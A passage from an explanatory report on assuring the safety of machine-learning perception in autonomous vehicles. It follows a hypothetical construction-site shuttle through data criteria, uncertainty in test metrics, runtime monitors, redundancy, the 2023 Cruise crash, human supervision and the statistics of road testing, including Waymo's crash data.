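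Recent research has concentrated on this stage. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the available methods, and *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) works through requirements for a car's perception component. Paterson and colleagues still list how to define precise safety metrics as an open question.

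### What the pictures must contain

AMLAS sets four criteria for the pictures, which stand in for a written specification.

Relevance means that the pictures resemble what the component will receive in use. Photographs taken from cars on public roads show few hard hats and little scaffolding, and the camera is at a different height, so the shuttle's makers would need pictures from its own camera on real building sites. In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove the signs that British roads don't have and argue that the camera that took the pictures is similar enough to the car's.

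To meet the completeness criterion, the data must cover the conditions in the robustness requirements. Paterson and colleagues find too little heavy rain in their example data and add artificial rain to existing images. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the training data, but a reviewer should still ask for real rain in the verification images, because a network may cope with artificial rain and fail in a real downpour.

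Balance concerns the number of examples of each class. Dangerous cases are often rare. A camera that records a site for a month may never capture a person lying on the path, so the makers would have to stage such scenes. In the stop-sign example, the team finds too few pictures of some wildlife warning signs and merges them into one class. This balances the classes, but the detector can no longer tell a deer sign from a toad sign, which is acceptable only if the car responds to both signs the same way.

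Accuracy covers mistakes in collecting and labelling data. AMLAS's example requires each box to enclose the whole sign, including any hidden part, and the team trains its labellers and checks a random sample of their work. For the shuttle, the most dangerous mistake is to overlook a worker behind a pallet whom the detector also misses. The test then records no miss, because recall counts only labelled people. Hidden workers are hard for both labellers and the detector to spot, so this error will tend to make the detector look better than it is.

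### Choosing and checking the model

The team divides its pictures into three sets. It trains the network on development data and compares candidates on internal test data, while people outside the development team collect and keep the verification data. Training involves chance, so each run gives a different network, and a team may produce dozens that meet the requirements. It then chooses one with a good balance between missed people and false alarms, and records why.

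Choosing among candidate models is one reason to keep the verification data separate. If a team picks the best of 50 candidates using one set of images, the winner's score will partly reflect a chance fit to those images and will usually drop on new ones.

Reused networks need the same scrutiny. Paterson and colleagues start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, reasoning that the road scenes are similar. The shuttle's makers couldn't justify reuse as easily, because people crouching beside a trench rarely appear in road scenes.

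AMLAS calls for difficult verification images, so the independent team looks for realistic cases likely to cause errors, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A deliberately hard set helps find weaknesses but, like Wiesbrock's unbalanced sets of cats and dogs, can't show how often the detector will fail in use. To estimate that rate, the shuttle's makers need a second set that reflects how often each condition occurs on site, and they should report the two results separately.

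### How much is a good recall score worth?

Even a representative test gives only an estimate. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, propose a way to calculate how much doubts about a test should weaken its result. They represent a result by three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the detector succeeds, disbelief, and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, these are:

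belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

More test pictures reduce the uncertainty. The estimated success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, because the method treats success and failure as equally likely when there is no evidence.

A detector that succeeds 39,800 times and fails 200 times in a test has a recall of 99.5 per cent. The uncertainty is 0.00005, and the lower limit of the 95 per cent interval is 99.4 per cent. If the requirement is 98 per cent, the detector seems to pass easily.

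The next step accounts for doubts about the test itself. Engineers assign one degree of trust to the labels and another to the claim that the pictures represent real use. The method multiplies belief and disbelief by both values and adds the amount removed to uncertainty. Suppose trust is 0.99 in the labels and 0.995 in representativeness (both invented), which multiply to 0.985. Belief falls from 0.995 to 0.980, disbelief stays close to 0.005, and uncertainty rises to 0.015. The estimate becomes 0.980 + 0.0075, or 98.76 per cent, which is still above the requirement. But the lower limit drops to about 96.3 per cent, so the test no longer shows that the detector meets the requirement.

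This is a large adjustment for doubts of 1 per cent and half a per cent. It leaves the result with about as much weight as a perfectly trustworthy test on 131 pictures. Testing ten times as many pictures would hardly change the lower limit, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels and the choice of pictures. The makers would gain more by having a second team relabel a sample.

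Herd and Burton apply the method to a network that found 470 of the 480 construction signs in its test set. They give a lower limit of 95.6 per cent, or 94 per cent after allowing for errors in the network's confidence scores. The limit would fall to 91 per cent if the data covered 99 per cent of the listed combinations of conditions, and to 70 per cent if it covered 90 per cent. They label these as 95 per cent intervals, but the published figures fit a 99 per cent interval. At 95 per cent, the formulas give a first limit of 96.2 per cent. Fraunhofer, the research organisation where both worked, uses 96 and 95 per cent in its summary of the example. With either interval, the limit falls after allowing for confidence-score errors and falls further as coverage decreases.

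The adjusted figure should not be treated as a measured failure rate. Relabelling can provide evidence of how far to trust the labels, but trust in representativeness is largely a judgement. Splitting the uncertainty evenly is a convention, and a different split could put the estimate in the 39,800 example anywhere between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent. Herd and Burton accept that further studies must check how well such figures match real statistical uncertainty. The calculation is most useful for showing the makers which doubt weakens their evidence most.

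The calculation also treats each picture as an independent trial. If the 40,000 pictures are really 100 images of each of 400 people, the 200 failures could all come from two people the detector never found. Recall is still 99.5 per cent, but counting each person as one trial gives 398 successes and 2 failures, and the lower limit falls to 98.2 per cent even if all the labels are correct.

### What proofs and explanations can add

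Tests check individual pictures, but formal verification can sometimes prove how a neural network will behave across a whole range of them. An engineer takes one picture of a worker at 17 metres and describes mathematically how fog of a given density would change each pixel. A program then replaces each pixel's value with the range of values it could take at any density up to a limit, and calculates the range of possible results at each layer of the network. If "person" scores highest throughout the final range, this proves that the network will find that worker in any fog up to the limit. If it doesn't, the network may really fail in some of that fog, or the calculated ranges may have been too wide.

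Paterson and colleagues use a tool called DeepCert in this way. In their illustration, the stop-sign detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5 on a scale the engineers define. If the car will never encounter thicker fog in normal operation, the team can argue that it has met this part of the robustness requirement. They also point to a newer technique for object detectors, which can prove that a small change to an image won't make the detector lose an object it found. This is closer to the shuttle's problem than earlier proofs, which mostly concerned networks that assign a single label to a whole image.

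These techniques have severe limits. Paterson and colleagues reported in 2025 that the techniques could not yet handle networks as large as many used in industry. A proof also covers only variations of the supplied pictures, so it does not cover a worker with plasterboard if no picture resembles him. It depends on the fog formula resembling real fog. It shows that the network's answer is stable but not that it is correct, so a network that misses a worker in clear air could be proven to miss him in mist too.

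Explainability methods try to show why a network gave its answer, often by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced it most. Suppose the highlighted area is always the high-visibility vest. Engineers can edit the vests out of some pictures and test whether the detector still finds the people. If it doesn't, they have found the weakness before it endangers a visitor without a vest, and they can add a data requirement to address it.

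The explanation is useful here because it led to a test. On its own it is weak evidence, since a network may highlight the right area in a thousand pictures and fail on the next. It can even do harm, because a convincing picture of a highlighted worker may lead a reviewer to accept the network's output when it is wrong. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations whether or not they were correct.

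### Putting the model into the vehicle

The sixth stage covers moving the component from the developers' computers to the vehicle. In AMLAS's example, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's numbers with less precision. The detector could then miss signs it found before, so the team repeats its verification on the car's hardware. The team also logs its assumptions about the camera, the computer, the software and the surroundings, and checks each one against the finished vehicle.

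Some of these assumptions can stop being true later, so the last stage includes monitoring. Online monitoring compares the component's performance in use with its requirements, and the system needs a safe response when the component doesn't meet them. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves are still right. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps to diagnose prostate cancer. Use revealed that the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, and the developers had to reconsider their hazard analysis. The shuttle's detector could fail in a similar way if it correctly reported a person but drew the box around only his boots when the rest of his body was in the path.

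Teams have also applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, a wildfire alarm and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These projects show that engineers can carry out the method, but not that it makes components safer. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating its effectiveness. They designed AMLAS for networks that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning, and leave other kinds of machine learning and continuous assurance during operation to future work.

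### How the car and aircraft methods differ

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in 2024, covers much of the same material, and Paterson and colleagues count it among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. It is organised as a loop. The team derives safety requirements for the AI system, specifies and collects data, trains and tests the model, and then analyses the remaining errors and their possible causes. The team uses the findings to revise the requirements, the data or the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification treats data sets like components, with their own lifecycle of requirements, design, checking and maintenance. If the shuttle's detector missed people on the ground, a team following this method would check whether the requirement, the pictures or the network was at fault, and repeat the process from there.

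The European aviation agency EASA calls its method learning assurance and draws it as a W, made of two joined Vs. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a single V, with design steps going down one side and the matching checks coming up the other. In EASA's first V, the team goes from requirements through data to a trained model, then checks that model. In the second, it converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer, then checks the converted version and its integration against the requirements. The second V is needed because conversion can change the model's outputs, a danger that AMLAS leaves to its deployment stage. A separate standard for machine learning in aircraft, which the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing together, was still a draft when Tan described it.

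A team would collect similar evidence about requirements, data, training and the final hardware whether it followed AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 or EASA's process. AMLAS adds a structure for the argument that connects this evidence to the safety claim, so a reviewer can more easily find a missing step. ISO/PAS 8800 focuses more on the causes of errors, and would suit the shuttle's makers best once they had a working detector with known weaknesses. EASA's process is the strictest about separating the trained model from the one that flies. A team could sensibly combine them, but it would still have to justify its own limit on missed people and check whether its pictures include the workers its detector can't see.

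## How can the design limit harm when a learned component is wrong?

The shuttle's makers have to design the rest of the vehicle on the assumption that its detector will one day miss someone standing in front of the vehicle, because tests can show that the detector rarely misses people but not whom it will miss next.

SACE covers this work in its fifth and sixth stages, partly through HAZOP studies, which use a list of prompt words to identify how each output could go wrong. Hawkins and colleagues suggest two extra prompts for autonomous systems, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The second describes the shuttle's worst case, in which the detector wrongly reports an empty path. Because the path is usually empty, the error can't be detected from the report alone, so protection has to come from elsewhere in the design.

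### A simple checker beside a complex controller

Engineers often pair a complex controller with a small conventional program that can overrule it. On the shuttle, the controller would plan the route and speed. The small program would calculate the stopping distance and brake whenever an object was closer than that. It might be only a few dozen lines long, so reviewers could read all of it and perhaps prove it correct. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a program a guard. They accept guards that contain some machine learning, provided that simpler guards protect against the mistakes of these guards and the last guard in the series uses only conventional engineering.

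The checker is one kind of runtime monitor, a part that watches the system during operation and triggers a safe response when the system crosses a limit. Monitors can also track slow trends. If the average distance at which the detector first detects people fell from 30 metres to 25 over a month (invented figures), the lens might be getting dirty.

A monitor protects people only if its limits are right and its information is accurate. SACE says that a monitor should be independent of the parts it checks, but allows it to take the same inputs. If the shuttle's monitor gets its list of objects from the detector, it will inherit the detector's error and fail to brake correctly for the worker with the plasterboard. If it gets the camera images instead, it needs its own learned component to interpret them. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this problem affects most machines that move among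 people and vehicles.

A slow vehicle on a fenced site could use a simpler checker that brakes for anything solid the lidar detects in its path, without classifying it. The vehicle would stop for the plasterboard, and so before reaching the man behind it. It would also stop unnecessarily for a flapping tarpaulin, and on rough ground the checker might fail to distinguish a person lying in a rut from the ground.

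### Limits on speed and force

Limiting what the machine can do reduces harm even when no sensor has detected the person. Halving the shuttle's speed to 2.5 metres per second cuts its stopping distance on a wet surface from 12.5 metres to 3.75 and its energy in a collision to a quarter.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by Werling of BMW and colleagues, gives an example from lane-keeping systems. A violent steering error would overpower a driver even with both hands on the wheel. Limiting the steering force prevents this without any cameras, and the driver can correct the remaining, gentler errors. The design therefore depends on the driver holding the wheel.

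A force limit has to leave the machine able to do its job. If the loaded shuttle had a mass of 1,000 kilograms, for example, it would need about 490 newtons of driving force just to climb a 5 per cent slope. It would stall on the ramp under a lower limit, but even at 490 newtons it could press someone against a wall with a force equal to the weight of a 50-kilogram load.

Makers also have to balance safety against usefulness. In one of BMW's worked examples, simulation shows that most of the risk comes from the car's own speed. The engineers reject a lower top speed because drivers could then rarely use the system. Instead, they limit how much faster the car may travel than traffic in the next lane, since the dangerous vehicles come from there.

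### How much is redundancy worth?

Another option is to install several channels that look for people separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shuttle has a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own software, and that each misses one person in 1,000. The shuttle brakes when at least two of the three report someone, so a false alarm in a single channel can't stop it. It fails to brake only if two or three channels miss the same person. If their misses are independent, the probability is:

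P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where p = 0.001

This comes to about 3 misses in a million encounters, over 300 times better than one channel alone.

If 5 per cent of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all three channels at once, such as mud thrown up by a lorry, shared causes produce 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 misses in a million. Independent misses add about 3, making the total about 53. Common-cause failures, in which several supposedly separate parts fail for one shared reason, therefore account for almost all the remaining risk. Better sensors would hardly reduce the total unless they also dealt with shared causes such as mud.

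BMW's engineers use the same voting scheme to argue that redundancy reduces the amount of test data needed. In their example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. They estimate each sensor's miss rate by adding one to its misses and two to the encounters, as Herd and Burton's method does when nobody doubts the test. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. A team that tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, so the redundant design needs about a hundredth of the data.

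That factor assumes that the channels fail independently. If 5 per cent of an average channel's misses had a shared cause, the vote would fail about 11 times in 100,000. Testing the complete system could support that weaker claim with about 9,000 encounters, so the saving would shrink to a factor of nine. The 1,000 encounters can't show whether the true share is 5 per cent or zero, because they contain only three misses. To show directly that joint misses are as rare as one in 100,000, the team would need roughly as many encounters as the design was supposed to save.

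Independence therefore has to be justified mostly through engineering. BMW's engineers propose using sensors that work on different physical principles and networks trained on separate data. They also run test-track experiments to find out which conditions degrade each sensor. They present the factor of 100 as an illustration with simplified numbers, and their later examples undermine strict independence. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background, and rain both shortens detection distances and lengthens braking distances. Their full method models these shared influences, though they concede that the strength of a dependency is hard to estimate from rare failures. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce road testing, likewise finds that the reduction is easy to calculate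 but valid only after an analysis of shared failures, which requires detailed knowledge of the system's internals.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. For example, suppose a shuttle brakes only when at least two of its camera, lidar and radar channels detect an obstacle. If a person is lying still in its path and the lidar and radar software both treat him as part of the ground, the shuttle won't brake, even though the camera channel detected him. Letting any one channel trigger the brakes would fix this, but the shuttle would then stop for every channel's false alarms.

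### Recognising unfamiliar images

Some developers add an out-of-distribution monitor, which estimates how closely each image resembles the detector's training data. The monitor typically compares the network's activations for the new image with those for the training images and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs outside the operational design domain from inputs outside what the model has learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that its training data did include, and a monitor that looks for differences from those data is least likely to detect this failure.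 Such monitors are better suited to detecting a blurred camera, a loose mounting or unexpectedly thick fog.

The threshold determines how many false alarms the monitor raises. The shuttle's camera takes 36,000 images an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will raise about 360 false alarms an hour, when only three or four images are unfamiliar. A stricter threshold could cut the false alarms to one an hour, but the monitor would miss more unfamiliar images. Requiring several alarms in a row filters out momentary alarms, but the shuttle travels 2.5 metres during each half-second of delay.

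A monitor that flags unfamiliar images may flag some that the detector handles correctly. For example, a freshly painted blue container may be unlike anything in the training pictures, yet the detector may correctly find nobody in front of it. The monitor may also fail to flag an image in which the detector misses the worker with the plasterboard, because boards, boots and paths appear throughout the training data. Before relying on such a monitor, the makers need to measure how many of the detector's dangerous misses it flags, because a high score for telling building sites from motorways would not show this.

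### At the edge of the domain

In SACE's seventh stage, the team considers what happens when the machine leaves its domain while still operating by itself. This can happen suddenly, as when a flash flood covers a road, or gradually. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and can't detect when sleet has become snow.

The team first has to show that the machine can recognise the boundary of its operating domain. Often the machine can measure the relevant condition only indirectly. A car with a rainfall limit might use the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers, and treat itself as outside the domain whenever the wipers switch to their fast setting. This is acceptable if the fast setting starts below the rainfall limit. Machines need a margin because sensors are slow and noisy, so a drone with a wind limit of 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h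 as its boundary. Near the boundary, a machine may also switch rapidly between treating itself as inside and outside the domain. The designers can prevent this by making it stay in the outside state for a minimum period.

The shuttle's makers could put painted markers beside the path and restrict driving when the camera can't find them from 20 metres away. This tests visibility along the path itself. It would miss a patch of fog between two markers, so the makers would also have to justify the spacing they assume is adequate.

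Next, the team examines each change of control. A ship that is allowed to navigate autonomously only in wide channels will hand over to its crew repeatedly along a winding seaway. It can endanger people by keeping control too long in a narrow stretch, or by giving up control in a wide one when nobody on the bridge is ready. The team must also rule out some changes, such as starting autonomous operation while the ship is outside the domain.

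Finally, the team defines a minimum-risk strategy for when the system is outside its operating domain. A submersible that has sunk too deep can return to its domain by rising, but a car can't leave a storm by driving differently. The strategy must suit the location and the machine's condition. For example, a drone blown out to sea must not land as it would over a field. The team must verify the strategy like any other safety function.

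### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from both. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show the company in the best possible light.

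The woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A car with a human driver hit her there and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility. It then largely lost track of her. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The car sent its braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her before the car stopped.

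The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Then it began to pull over to enter a minimal risk condition, the stable state a system is meant to reach when it can't continue safely. It dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, it concluded that the car kept moving instead of making an emergency stop because it misjudged where the woman was, which part of it had hit her, and its own location. The car classified the collision as a side impact, partly because it relied on tracking data from just before the collision, when it had mostly lost track of her. Its lidars also had a poor view of the area close to its body. The fallback therefore depended on the same tracking whose failure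 had helped to cause the emergency.

Two cruder checks did help. The car first braked because something occupied the road ahead, which it treated as a possible pedestrian without recognising one. It later stopped dragging the woman because her body's resistance made a wheel slip, which triggered a stop. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Both checks support the case for monitors that don't need to recognise a person, although they acted too late to prevent serious injury.

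California's vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging when the two met the morning after the crash.

### Why stopping and pulling over need their own analysis

Despite its name, as Koopman notes, a minimal risk condition doesn't promise the lowest possible risk. Pulling over is often sensible, and stranded robotaxis had already brought Cruise public criticism for blocking streets. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. The shuttle's makers would face a similar choice:

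| Situation | Stop and stay | Move to the side |
|---|---|---|
| A person is under the shuttle | Avoids dragging them, but a wheel may rest on them | Drags or crushes them |
| The detector has failed and a lorry is close behind | The lorry may hit the shuttle | Safer, if the side of the path is clear |
| The site is on fire and the shuttle blocks the way out | Delays people's escape | Safer, if nobody is in the way |

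The shuttle often won't be able to tell which row applies. Its makers could require it to stay still after any impact until a person has looked underneath, because moving has the worst possible outcome. Koopman similarly recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a detected collision. Staying still also has risks. The Cruise car came to rest with a tyre on the woman's leg, and emergency crews asked the company to keep it in place while they worked to free her. Rescuers would therefore need a way to disable and lift the shuttle.

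### When can a design rely on a human supervisor?

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had not waited for them and was already dragging the woman. Koopman argues that a supervisor inside the car could have prevented the dragging, which seems likely, since even an inattentive person would have noticed the impact. But the supervisor in Uber's test car in Tempe was not watching the road. A person in the vehicle may therefore be good at preventing a second mistake after a collision but poor at preventing the mistake that leads to it.

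A human supervisor can be slow to take over. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering, because they had to understand the situation as well as react. At 5 metres per second, the shuttle would travel 175 metres in that time. The figure doesn't transfer directly, since pressing a stop button is much quicker than resuming a drive. But even a quick supervisor may be too late. Suppose, as an invented example, that he presses the button 2 seconds after realising that the shuttle has failed to detect someone. The detector has until the shuttle is 15 metres from the person to confirm a detection, and the brakes then take effect by 12.5 metres. If the supervisor waits to see whether the shuttle slows down, he learns of the failure at 12.5 metres and presses the button at 2.5 metres. The brakes need another half-second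 to take effect, so the shuttle reaches the person at full speed.

To stop the shuttle in time, the supervisor would have to press the button before the shuttle's own deadline, so he would also stop it for people it was about to detect anyway. A display of the people the shuttle has already detected might help, but only if he watches it constantly. Hawkins and colleagues consider people generally bad at such monitoring, especially when they rarely have anything else to do, but give no rate for how often supervisors fail to intervene in time. They add that people lose skills they seldom use, and that a supervisor who misunderstands what the machine is doing may override a safe action with a dangerous one.

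A supervisor's workload can be too high as well as too low. If five shuttles share one remote supervisor and each needs help six times an hour for two minutes (invented figures), helping them takes the whole hour. The requests would also tend to arrive together, because fog or low sun affects every shuttle at once.

One way to manage handovers is to predict how ready the person is. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) describes a project that trained a neural network to predict how quickly a distracted driver would take over. This could stop a car from handing control to someone unprepared, but it makes the human fallback depend on another learned component. The paper's review of 22 projects found only one, on AI for an ambulance service, that had used a method for understanding the wider work system around the technology. That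 system includes staffing, training and competing tasks, which affect whether a supervisor can do what the design requires.

Before the shuttle's makers count a supervisor as a safety measure, they should be able to show that:

- ordinary operators, after hours of uneventful watching, notice and respond within the time that each hazard allows;
- the information they need reaches them in time, including when the detector has reported nothing;
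- they can handle the busiest hour, when several shuttles need help at once;
- they practise rare emergencies often enough to stay competent;
- everyone knows who is in control, and the shuttle stays safe if nobody answers.

If the makers can't show this, they can still employ a supervisor, but the shuttle has to be safe enough without one.

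## How much can testing show?

The shuttle's makers now have a specification, a tested detector and a design that limits the harm when the detector fails. They still need to know how often the complete vehicle will hit someone. The most direct way to find out is to drive it and count the collisions, but a good vehicle has so few collisions that this takes years.

### How far is far enough?

Suppose a vehicle has one collision every D kilometres on average, at a constant rate. The probability that it travels T kilometres without a collision is:

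P(no collision) = e^(−T/D)

A vehicle that averages a distance D between collisions has a 5 per cent chance of covering three times D without one, and a vehicle that averages less has a smaller chance. If the shuttle covers that distance without a collision, its makers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that its average distance between collisions exceeds D. For an illustrative target of 3.85 million km, the shuttle would have to cover about 11.5 million km without a collision.

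If they want to allow for one collision, they need the distance at which a vehicle that just misses the target would have at most one collision only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−T/D) · (1 + T/D) = 0.05

The solution is T = 4.74D, or about 18.3 million km. The makers have to choose this distance before testing starts. If they plan to stop at 11.5 million km and continue to 18.3 million km only if a collision occurs, an inadequate vehicle gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing can rise from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

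Vehicles that are safer than the target also often fail the test. One that is twice as safe has only a 22 per cent chance of covering 3D without a collision, and even one that is ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time.

For the shuttle, suppose the target is one collision per million km (an invented figure). Ten shuttles, each driving 2,000 hours a year at 5 metres per second, cover 360,000 km a year, so showing that they meet the target would take more than eight years without a collision. Less demanding requirements are much easier to test. For example, the detector has to confirm 999 of every 1,000 people in time, and about 3,000 encounters without a miss would show that it does.

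All these figures hold only if the collision rate stays constant, one collision does not make another more likely, the test driving resembles the driving in use, and the software does not change. On a building site, the collision rate changes as soon as interior work begins and workers start carrying plasterboard. Test driving at night on empty paths adds distance quickly but does not resemble the driving in use.

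The makers also have to justify D. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains how ISO 21448 does this for automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision by braking needlessly. In the standard's example, needless braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions by human drivers. The makers calculate D by dividing the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions, and they can add a safety factor. The target is strict because most needless braking doesn't end in a collision, but lenient because the system won't prevent every collision that human drivers cause.

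### What a large driverless fleet has shown

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to American roads in a report for the research institute RAND. Human drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

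Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of all human-driven passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same counties, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It counts every crash involving contact with one of its cars, whoever was at fault, unless the car was parked in a valid space.

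| Outcome of the crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals exclude uncertainty in the human rate, which is small because humans drive so much further.

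The newest peer-reviewed analysis, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), is also by Waymo's researchers and covers the first 56.7 million miles. It found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The later data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of that kind where human drivers would have had 404. For pedestrians, the figures are 7 and 93. The reduction in rear-end collisions was only about half, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169.

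The comparison has several weaknesses. Waymo produces it, although other researchers can check it against the crash reports that federal rules require. Human drivers don't report every crash, so the human figure for injury crashes includes a correction based on a national estimate that 32 per cent go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that partly addresses this. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injury. These reductions were almost as large as those measured against all cars. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because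 its figures for human mileage are annual averages.

None of these weaknesses seems large enough to explain an 80 per cent reduction in injuries. The data provide much weaker evidence about rarer outcomes. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so having none is strong evidence that the fleet is safer. In Atlanta, they would have had about 1.9, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

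Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Even a record with no deaths would only support a claim of at most one death per 90 million miles, about the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The mildest crashes are hard to compare because Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, while human drivers leave most such crashes unreported.

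These results come from one company's cars after release, on city streets with little snow. Waymo says they don't establish whether its system is safe enough, and that it decides this by other means before each release. The shuttle's makers also need evidence before release, so they have to create dangerous situations deliberately.

### Scenario tests, simulators, tracks and trials

In scenario-based testing, a team chooses situations that matter and checks how the system handles each one. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a worker steps out from behind a container". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, perhaps a distance of 2 to 20 metres and a walking speed of 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes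 every value so that the team can run it.

With five parameters and ten values for each, this description produces 100,000 concrete scenarios. Random sampling mostly finds easy cases. Hodge and her co-authors instead use one language model to propose difficult scenarios and a second to criticise them, then run the results in a simulator and generate more scenarios like those that caused problems. They report that this method finds more hazards than simpler ones.

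Like a deliberately hard set of test pictures, such a search can't show how often the shuttle will fail in use. To estimate a collision rate, the makers would have to multiply each scenario's frequency by its probability of ending in a collision, add up the results, and allow for scenarios nobody thought of. ISO 21448 treats these unforeseen scenarios separately and recommends exploratory driving and long fleet trials to look for them.

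A simulator can run thousands of scenarios quickly, including ones too dangerous to stage. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) describes three kinds of simulation. The first simulates the whole system, the second runs the real software, and the third runs that software on the vehicle's own hardware. Even in the third, engineers have to simulate what the sensors receive, which is difficult.

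Waymo used simulation to address the shortage of data on deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations provide evidence about situations that the fleet rarely meets, but the reliability of that evidence depends on how well the simulator represents the sensors and the other driver's reactions.

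A simulator therefore needs its own tests. The shuttle's makers could run the same 60 scenarios (an invented number) on a track and in the simulator. For each scenario, they would compare the distance at which the detector confirms the person, the delay before the brakes act and the place where the shuttle stops. Comparing only whether the shuttle stopped in time could hide two errors that cancel out, such as simulated people who are too easy to detect and simulated brakes that are too weak. The makers should decide beforehand how much difference they will accept, and set aside some track runs that are never used to adjust the simulator.

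If a simulator matches real-world tests in rain and daylight, that is still no evidence that it will match them in low sun. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for grasping space debris that researchers tested in simulation and on a physical rig. In simulation, the system appeared to meet some requirements that the hardware could not meet. A crude simulator can still be useful for finding faults, because engineers can check each failure on the real vehicle. False passes are harder to catch because nothing draws attention to them.

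On a test track, the makers can use the complete shuttle, with real sensors and brakes, and repeat a rare situation as often as they like, but they have to use dummies and can build only a few layouts. For a simple emergency-braking system, a team can test the worst cases and argue that easier ones are covered. Åsljung points out that the worst case for an autonomous vehicle is often unclear. The shuttle's detector may find a person standing in heavy rain but miss a worker carrying plasterboard in sunshine, even though the first looks like a harder test.

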